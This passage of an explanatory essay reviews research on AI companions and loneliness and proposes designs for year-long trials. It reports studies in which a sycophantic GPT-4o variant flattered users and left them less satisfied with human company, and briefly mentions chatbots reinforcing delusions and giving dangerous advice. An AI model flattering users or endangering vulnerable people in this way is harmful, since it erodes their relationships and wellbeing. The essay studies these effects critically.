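Dunn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that social connection is more stable because it is part of how people see themselves, so chatbot use would not shift it quickly. That is plausible, but a link on only one of the two measures could also be due to chance, and Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory. Folk told the news site 404 Media that the effects were small and about the same size in both directions. Folk also cautioned against calling the pattern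 a "spiral", since other changes in people's lives could make them both lonelier and more inclined to use chatbots.

### What earlier answers can and can't show

Studies like this use people's earlier answers to predict their later ones. A simple version of the model is

L₂ = a + bL₁ + cU₁

L₁ and L₂ are a person's loneliness at the first and second surveys, and U₁ is their chatbot use at the first. b measures how strongly earlier loneliness predicts later loneliness, and c measures how much lonelier heavier chatbot users are at the second survey than lighter users who started out equally lonely. A second equation predicts later chatbot use from earlier use and earlier loneliness.

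Suppose two men rate their isolation at 4 out of 7 in January, and only one of them talks to a chatbot. If the chatbot user rates his isolation at 4.3 in May and the other man still rates his at 4, the 0.3 difference contributes to c.

Loneliness in May can't have caused someone to use a chatbot in January, but something else could have led to both. For example, his closest friend might have started a new relationship before Christmas and begun seeing him less. He might then have turned to a chatbot in January and become lonelier by May, even if the chatbot did him no harm. Folk and Dunn accounted for major events such as breakups and moving house, but a friendship that fades gradually is harder to capture in a questionnaire.

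Imprecise answers cause another problem. Lonely people are more likely to use chatbots, so if two people both answer 4, the one who uses a chatbot is probably somewhat lonelier than a 4. That person is likely to give a higher answer at the next survey, so c will be positive even if chatbots have no effect on loneliness.

A broad scale usually measures people more precisely than one question, which leaves less room for this error. On the broad scale, the link from chatbot use to loneliness was not significant. This is the expected result if the chatbots did no harm, but it also fits Dunn's explanation.

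Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI follow-up, which linked sustained use to slightly lower wellbeing, has a similar weakness. So does the link between heavy use and loneliness in the OpenAI and MIT trial. The randomised trial of the chatbot Sam came from Dunn's own lab, and according to UBC News, the researchers caution that it does not show that chatbots make people lonelier.

### Replika users on Reddit

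Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, studied Reddit posts instead of asking people how they felt. They identified users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and compared each person's posts from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. They matched 1,984 Replika users with three comparison groups, based on how much people had posted and the language they had used: people who posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who posted about films or cute animals. Software trained on posts from support forums then estimated how many of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

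The researchers estimated Replika's effect using difference-in-differences, subtracting the change in each comparison group from the change among Replika users. They estimated that using Replika raised the share of posts expressing loneliness by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points and the share expressing suicidal thoughts by 0.61 to 1.39 points, depending on the comparison group. Replika users also wrote more about relationships with other people.

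But the Replika users hardly wrote more about loneliness than before. Their average rose by 0.03, while the comparison groups' averages fell by 0.30 to 0.47, so almost all of the difference comes from the comparison groups writing less about loneliness. The result for suicidal thoughts is more worrying, because the Replika users' figure rose by 0.12 while the comparison groups' figures fell by 0.10 to 0.19.

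The matching may have caused some of this. To match lonely Replika users, the researchers needed film fans who had written about loneliness unusually often. Some of these film fans were probably lonelier than usual that year and would have written about loneliness less the next year anyway. This regression to the mean would be weaker among Replika users if they were lonelier in general.

People may also join a Replika forum because their lives are getting worse. They may explain in a post that they downloaded the app because they were lonely, and the software could count the post as lonely even if they feel better now. Some people may also have started using Replika long before they joined a forum.

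Replika abruptly removed its erotic roleplay feature in early 2023, near the start of the period from which the researchers drew their users. Yuan and colleagues note that the change distressed many people. Some of the distress in the posts may therefore come from losing part of a companion rather than from having one.

### People who say a companion helped them

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of companion apps, whose accounts are hard to classify as help or harm. One young woman said Replika had taught her to think before making decisions. She also said she no longer saw much need for friends, and that when she tried to put people first, she usually ended up in bed chatting with Replika. A widowed man had trouble keeping conversations going with a friend, so he practised on a fictional character who resembled her. He said this helped him organise his thoughts.

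In an earlier survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, 30 said that it had curbed their suicidal thoughts, according to Khazanah Research Institute. But according to 404 Media's *AI Chatbot Credited With Preventing Suicide. Should It Be?*, users have also blamed Replika for mental health crises. The survey included only people who had used the app for at least a month, so it missed anyone who quit sooner, and it can't show what would have happened to the 30 students without Replika. Still, if even a few of them are right, the benefit to them far outweighs a slight increase in the average user's loneliness.

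There is experimental evidence that practising with AI can bring people closer to others. In a study that the Association for Psychological Science describes, Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the other half talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who prepared were more likely to have the conversation. Time spent with a chatbot therefore doesn't always come at the expense of time with people.

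The Chinese study in which Replika users were still less lonely after five months also counts against the idea that harm builds up over time. But Hedrih reports that those students followed a plan that included deep conversations and psychological assessments by the chatbot, so their results may not generalize well to people who use Replika without one.

### Three weeks with a flattering AI

Random assignment avoids the problem that lonely people seek out chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned people to different versions of GPT-4o to test whether flattery changes how they feel about human company. They recruited 1,400 American adults, most of whom had 12 conversations with the model about personal matters over three weeks. The sycophantic version agreed with participants, the neutral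 one presented several perspectives, and the challenging one questioned their views. A fourth group had no AI.

People with the sycophantic AI ended up less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people with the neutral one (an average of 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.20 SD). The two groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so the sycophantic AI seems to have changed how people saw their social lives without making them withdraw.

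The researchers think satisfaction differed because the sycophantic AI made other people look worse by comparison. Participants who used the neutral AI felt more understood by people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. For those who used the sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points. Statistically, the smaller gap accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. But the researchers randomly assigned the AI's style, not the gap, so the evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that the style mattered.

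Ibrahim and colleagues ran a separate experiment with 1,099 people to test another explanation, that people thought less of a friend after complaining about the friend to the AI and being told they were right. One conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more, though twelve conversations might have.

These results apply to flattery, not to having a companion. The trial compared a flattering AI with a neutral one, so satisfaction might have been just as low in people who used no AI. The neutral version was also unusual because the researchers used a second step to remove any validating language from its replies. They chose topics where agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, not one of the trial's main outcomes.

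The finding still matters for companions because many are probably sycophantic, as the warmer models in the British trial were. People seem to like sycophancy, at least at first. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice.

### Two weeks without AI

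A trial that gives people a chatbot for three weeks can't recreate the habits of someone who has used one for two years. Zhao and colleagues instead studied existing users, randomly assigning 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked whether people had messaged ChatGPT from another device.

The people who gave up AI for two weeks became 0.10 SD less lonely than the control group. They also saw others in person more often and felt they had more social support. Two weeks after they could use AI again, they were still 0.16 SD less lonely than the control group. Their mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly at either point.

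Little of this involved companionship. About 84% of the participants said they used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, and only 3.2% of the topics in the collected conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that practical help from AI replaces small exchanges with people, such as asking a relative for a recipe or a colleague for ideas. When asked how their social lives had changed, 7.7% of those who gave up AI described turning to people for something they would otherwise have asked an AI, but 42% reported little or no change.

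This is the best evidence so far that AI can displace human contact, but it doesn't show what would happen if lonely people gave up their AI companions. They might call a friend, or they might have nobody to call and feel worse.

The participants also knew whether they had given up AI for two weeks or for a day, and may have guessed what the researchers expected. Those who gave it up for two weeks might have treated the break as a chance to see more people. If so, part of the benefit would be a novelty effect of the break, which might not last through a longer one. Everyone in the study had also said they would give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded the people who relied on it most.

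In the two-week group, 86% finished the main part of the study, compared with 74% of the control group. If the controls who left were less lonely than those who stayed, giving up AI would look more helpful than it was. The researchers got similar results when they adjusted for the dropouts, but they could adjust only for differences they had measured.

The lasting effect is also hard to interpret. At the follow-up, people who had given up AI for two weeks said they were still using it less than the control group, but ChatGPT records, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference. The reduction in loneliness may have outlasted the break, or people may have continued to use AI less.

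### Does the harm grow?

Randomised studies support several of the harms discussed here, at least over a few weeks. The French trial and Zhao and colleagues' experiment found greater loneliness. Zhao and colleagues also found less contact with others, and Ibrahim and colleagues' trial found lower satisfaction with human company. The best randomised evidence for growing reliance is the British trial's comparison of warm and cold models. However, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found no significant effect on social health when they compared Replika with word games.

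None of these trials lasted longer than about a month, so they can't show whether the harm keeps growing after that. The claim that it builds up over a year rests on the studies that used surveys and Reddit posts, which are also the most vulnerable to the objection that lonely people seek out chatbots.

In the deactivation experiment, giving up AI reduced loneliness more in people who had been using ChatGPT for longer, which is a hint that harm may build up. Daily hours of use made no difference. Perhaps it takes months for people to lose the habit of asking each other for help. But participants weren't randomly assigned a start date, and early users may differ from later ones in other ways. The quick improvement is mildly reassuring, because two weeks without AI would probably not have made people less lonely if long use had permanently damaged their friendships.

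Some of these costs may appear quickly. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an AI and then imagined talking about it with someone close to them. After one conversation with the sycophantic version, people expected to need more effort to make that person understand (by 0.18 SD) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 SD). In the three-week trial, the sycophantic AI's users also became more inclined to seek advice from the AI instead of from friends and family, and this shift appeared early and persisted. Even a very short trial could detect costs like these if researchers asked participants about their friends as well as the chatbot.

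## How to test an AI companion for effects that last

Almost every randomised trial of AI companions so far has ended within about five weeks, too early to show whether benefits fade or harms grow over a year. Longer trials would help, but during them people drop out, seasons change and companies replace the model. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues (2016) warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that problems such as survivor bias may affect the results of a long experiment more than the product does. Google, Microsoft and other companies have developed methods for dealing with such problems, and most of these methods would also work for companions.

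### Measure both groups repeatedly

The starting point is to survey the companion group and the control group on the same dates. To find out whether the effect has changed since the first survey, researchers subtract the control group's change from the treatment group's:

change in effect = [T(t) − T(1)] − [C(t) − C(1)]

Sadeghi and colleagues use this calculation to look for novelty effects at Microsoft. In one experiment, with about 300,000 users in each group, an app showed some people a special page about its new features when they first opened it after an update. Over the first three days, these people viewed the app's regular page 5.1% less than the control group, which would have looked like a serious loss if the experiment had stopped there. The difference shrank to 1.5% in the second week and 1.2% in the third, by which time it could easily have been chance.

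Surveys should be closest together at the start, when a fading effect changes fastest. Giving everyone the questionnaires twice before the trial and ignoring the first set of answers would also help, since people tend to report more negative feelings the first time.

### Separate free use from scheduled use

A good trial would randomly assign some people to scheduled sessions, to test what regular conversation with a companion does, and others to free access, to test what happens when people get the app and can ignore it.

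Suppose a companion makes anyone who talks to it regularly 0.20 SD less lonely, and this effect never fades. After six months, only 30% of the free-use group still talk to it, and those who stopped have kept none of the benefit. The average effect in that group is 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06 SD, while in the scheduled group it is still 0.20 SD. In a study with only the free-use group, this drop in use would look like the companion becoming less effective. If the effect shrank in both groups, the conversations themselves would probably be helping less.

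Researchers need to count everyone in the free-use group, including those who quit. *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects* (Simionato, Tonon and colleagues, 2026) simulates a streaming service that shows extra ads. The ads barely changed long-run clicks among users who stayed, but reduced total clicks by driving others away.

### Compare new and experienced users on the same day

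Even with a control group, an effect can shrink because of the season or a model update. Google had this problem when it studied whether people learn to ignore ads, and Hohnhold and colleagues describe two solutions.

One way to test for lasting effects is to show both groups the same ads once the experiment is over. If people who saw many poor ads for three months still click less than the others, the difference must come from what they saw earlier. The drawback is that researchers learn nothing until the end.

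The other solution gives results while the experiment is still running. Google showed one fixed group of users the new ads every day. Each day it also picked a fresh random group from a large pool of people who normally saw the old ads, and showed them the new ads for that day only. Both groups saw the same ads on the same date and differed only in how long they had been seeing them, so any difference in clicks came from experience with the new ads.

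A companion trial could do this by randomly choosing when people start. Suppose one group starts in January and another in June, and researchers measure how much less lonely people feel after a conversation:

| | First week of January | First week of June |
|---|---|---|
| Started in January | 8 points | 3 points |
| Started in June | | 6 points |

The January group's relief has fallen by 5 points. New users in June get 6 points of relief, 2 fewer than the January group got at first, so 2 points of the fall probably come from the season, an update or something else that affects everyone. The other 3 come from having used the companion for five months.

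To compare new and experienced users fairly, everyone must have the same version of the model on any given day. People who have quit also need to come back for one test conversation, or the experienced group will include only those who still like the companion. Start dates must also be assigned at random. Zhao and colleagues did not do this when they compared newer and longer-term ChatGPT users.

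This method splits the participants into smaller groups, which makes its estimates less precise. Sadeghi and colleagues simulated a 14-day experiment with a new group starting each day and compared it with an ordinary two-group experiment. With the daily starts, the estimate of the novelty effect's initial size was about half as precise, and the estimate of how fast the effect faded was nearly useless. Simionato and colleagues recover much of the lost precision by combining every available comparison between newer and older users and giving the more precise ones more weight. In their simulations, this halved the margin of error compared with Google's method. A companion trial could also keep its groups larger by using two or three start dates instead of 14.

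### Take the companion away

After people have used a companion for a year, researchers could withdraw it from a random half of them. Those who lose it should become lonelier than those who keep it if the companion still helps, and less lonely if it has been doing harm.

The first days after losing a companion could be misleading, though, because someone may be miserable for a week even if it had long since stopped doing them any good. Similarly, a coffee drinker who quits may get a headache, but that doesn't show that coffee had been curing headaches. Researchers therefore need to follow people for at least several weeks.

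Zhao and colleagues found that some changes took time to appear when people gave up AI assistants. The difference in daily social interactions between these people and the control group grew over the two-week break. Two weeks after the break ended, those who had taken it also felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the control group did. They had not felt this way relative to the control group when the break ended.

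The control group took a one-day break, which gave both groups a similar task. This made it harder for participants to guess what the researchers expected, and it was meant to keep dropout more even between the groups. A trial of an AI companion could also give its control group a short break, but researchers should warn participants in advance and exclude anyone for whom suddenly losing the companion could be dangerous.

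### Work out how much the dropouts could matter

Dropout was still uneven in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. In the two-week group, 233 of 306 people (76%) answered the final follow-up survey, compared with 209 of 319 (66%) in the control group. Nobody knows how lonely the people who didn't answer were, but researchers can calculate how much their answers could have changed the result.

A common method is to remove people from the group with the higher response rate until the two rates match. Here, that means about 33 people from the two-week group. Removing the loneliest gives the result most favourable to giving up AI, and removing the least lonely gives the least favourable. The true effect on people who would have answered in either group lies between these two results, provided that the longer break made nobody less likely to answer.

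If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, uneven dropout turns the reported reduction of 0.16 SD into a range from a reduction of about 0.42 SD to an increase of about 0.10 SD, before allowing for chance. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow the range. The finding may well be right, but dropout alone could explain it.

It is better to lose fewer people in the first place, for example by paying them to answer surveys whether or not they still use the companion. Akbulut and colleagues excluded anyone who missed any of five daily sessions, a rule that would leave almost nobody in a year-long trial.

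### How many people a trial needs

Researchers usually want a trial to have 80% power at the 5% level. This means that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it, and if there is no effect, only a 5% chance of finding one by mistake. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is about

n = 15.7/d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations. Because d is squared, an effect half as large requires four times as many people. For the invented companion whose effect fades from 0.40 to 0.05 SD, the numbers are:

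| Time | Effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 SD | 98 |
| Week 1 | 0.30 SD | 174 |
| Week 4 | 0.14 SD | about 800 |
| Long run | 0.05 SD | about 6,300 |

A trial with 98 people in each group is large enough to detect the first-day effect but has only about a 6% chance of detecting the lasting one. It would also exaggerate any lasting effect it detected, because with so few people a difference must be at least 0.28 SD to be significant, and that is more than five times the true effect.

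Showing that the effect has shrunk takes far fewer people than showing that a small effect remains. The fall from 0.40 to 0.05 is 0.35 SD, and about 130 people per group are enough to detect it if scores on the two dates have a correlation of 0.5. So a trial of moderate size can show that most of a large benefit has gone, but not whether any of it is left.

Dropout raises these numbers. If a fifth of people leave, a trial must start with about 7,900 per group to finish with 6,300. Fréget and colleagues planned for 20% dropout in the French trial. Adjusting for people's loneliness at the start cuts the numbers by about half if the first and last scores correlate at 0.7.

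Most companion trials are much smaller. Akbulut and colleagues wanted 380 people per group to detect effects of 0.30 SD, with higher power and a stricter test than the formula assumes. That sample size is reasonable for a five-day trial, but a year-long trial of the same size could miss most of the effects a companion is likely to have.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disorder. Companies that sell a companion for friendship usually don't claim that it treats anything, so they may never have to run a trial for the FDA.

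Even for chatbots meant as treatment, the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025) sets no minimum study length. It says the right duration depends on factors such as what the device does, how the disorder develops and how long people are expected to use the treatment. It also describes control groups that use a product matched to the real one except for its therapeutic part, which would remove much of the novelty effect from the comparison. The document is a basis for discussion, not official guidance. At the time of publication, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI, but none for mental health.

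Outside experts on the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed a hypothetical chatbot for depression. If it were to be sold without a prescription, they wanted independent trials "over a substantial duration of time," according to the *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025), which doesn't specify a length. They also doubted that people on a waiting list make a good control group. The *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) adds that they wanted long-term safety data before any sale without a prescription, and monitoring for overuse after release.

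In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper asking the public how it should evaluate medical devices that use generative AI, both before and after they go on sale.

It makes more sense to base a trial's length on how long people are expected to use the product, which is the FDA's criterion, than to set one minimum for every trial. A chatbot for exam nerves needs a shorter trial than one for chronic depression. By the FDA's criterion, four weeks is too short for a companion that people may talk to for years.

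### Objections to long trials

The most obvious objection to long trials is cost. Hohnhold and colleagues call their long-term studies laborious, expensive and slow, and even Google ended up with very few of them. But a year-long companion trial needn't cost 12 times as much as a one-month trial. Much of the money in existing trials goes to paying people to talk to a chatbot, which is unnecessary in a free-use group. Companies could run a trial even more cheaply by withholding a new feature from a small random share of users for a year.

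A long trial may also deny lonely people in the control group something that helps them, though nobody knows yet whether companions help over a year. The control group can keep seeing friends and therapists, and if start dates are random, most participants get the companion eventually.

A trial could expose people to a harmful product for months, so an independent committee should check the results after each survey and stop the trial if people are clearly getting worse. It should not stop the trial just because people feel better in the first month, because the trial is meant to find out whether the improvement lasts.

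The hardest objection to answer is that the model will be out of date before the trial ends. At the FDA's meeting, Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research group NCHR, said that evaluating systems that change constantly is nearly impossible. A trial can't show the one-year effect of a model released last month, but it can test the companion as a service, updates included, which is how people use it. The comparison between new and experienced users would still show whether people tire of it. Some of the most important effects, such as whether people gradually stop calling their friends, may depend more on human habits than on the model version.

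### When early results can stand in for late ones

Researchers could rely less on long studies if something they can measure in the first week reliably predicted the effect after a year. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report that Google users became more or less willing to click on ads depending on how relevant earlier ads had been and how good the pages they linked to were. Google could measure both quickly and used them to predict long-term effects.

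But it first needed long studies to learn which early measures worked. Nobody has done this for companions, and a plausible measure can rise when the product gets worse. Dmitriev and colleagues note that if a search engine gives worse results, people search more at first and later abandon it. Someone might also send a companion more messages because it keeps misunderstanding them.

Early enjoyment is a poor candidate, since in the British trial it overstated later enjoyment and came with no gain in wellbeing.

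Researchers would need several long trials of different companions to learn whether those that produce more early relief also leave people less lonely a year later. It isn't enough for an early measure to predict how individuals will do, since people who feel better after their first chat may also be less lonely a year later simply because they are more cheerful in general.

Time with friends may be a better predictor of lasting effects than enjoyment. In an exploratory analysis, Zhao and colleagues found that changes in how much people socialised after one week without AI, and in how satisfied they were with their socialising, partly explained their loneliness at the end of the break. But that prediction covers only about a week, so it is weak evidence about effects over a year.

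### What a short study can show

Short studies can answer some questions. If a chatbot encourages a suicidal user to harm themselves, one conversation is enough to show that it is dangerous. According to the FDA's summary of the meeting, two researchers presented evidence of language models reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous advice. Companies should not need a year-long trial before fixing these problems.

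A short study can also measure relief after a conversation, compare two versions of a companion over the first weeks of use, or rule out a large, rapid drop in loneliness.

### A specimen design

The following trial would test whether a companion's effect on loneliness lasts for a year. It would recruit 8,400 adults who are at least sometimes lonely and don't already use a companion, and randomly divide them into four groups of 2,100:

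- Free use: these people get the companion at the start and use it as much or as little as they like.
- Scheduled use: they get it at the start and agree to talk to it for 15 minutes on five days a week.
- Late start: they get it after 26 weeks and then use it freely.
- Control: they don't get it until the trial is over.

People without the companion get a word-game app, so everyone starts with something new. If a quarter of each group drops out, about 1,575 people remain, which is enough to detect an effect of 0.10 SD.

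| Week | What happens |
|---|---|
| −2 and 0 | Everyone answers the questionnaires twice; the trial begins |
| 1, 4, 12 and 26 | Surveys of all four groups |
| 26 | The late-start group gets the companion |
| 27 and 30 | Surveys that compare new and experienced users |
| 52 | Survey; a random half of the free-use and scheduled groups loses access |
| 54 and 56 | Final surveys; afterwards anyone can have the companion |

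The main outcome is a loneliness scale that covers the past week. Each survey also measures depression, life satisfaction, time spent with friends and how satisfying that time was. Everyone with access to the companion has one test conversation with it in each survey week, even if they have otherwise stopped using it. They rate their loneliness before and after the conversation, and how much they enjoyed it.

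To measure wanting, the researchers ask people how often they feel an urge to open the app and how much they would have to be paid to give it up for a week. Fréget and colleagues planned a similar question about money for the French trial. The app records how much people use it, and the researchers count anyone who quits as zero use.

The researchers should publish in advance how they will interpret the results for loneliness:

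| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The benefit shrinks by at least 0.10 SD between weeks 1 and 52 in both the free-use and scheduled groups, and new users benefit more than experienced ones in week 27 | The benefit fades as people get used to the companion |
| The benefit shrinks with free use but not with scheduled use | People stop using the companion, but it still works for those who talk to it |
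| The benefit shrinks, but new and experienced users benefit equally in week 27 | The season, an update or a change in the control group is a likelier cause than familiarity |
| The benefit is about the same in weeks 1 and 52, and the margin of error rules out a fall of 0.10 SD | The benefit doesn't fade much within a year |
| Users are lonelier than the control group in week 52 but not in week 4, and improve after losing access | The companion does harm that builds up |
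| Users are no less lonely than the control group at any point | There is no detectable benefit that could fade |

Enjoyment could fall in any of these cases, and that alone would not count as evidence that the benefit had faded.

This trial would still miss a lasting effect of 0.05 SD. A team with less money could leave out the scheduled group and the withdrawal of access, and would then need a quarter fewer participants. The team would still learn whether the benefit of having a companion lasts, but not whether any decline happened because the conversations stopped helping or because people stopped having them.
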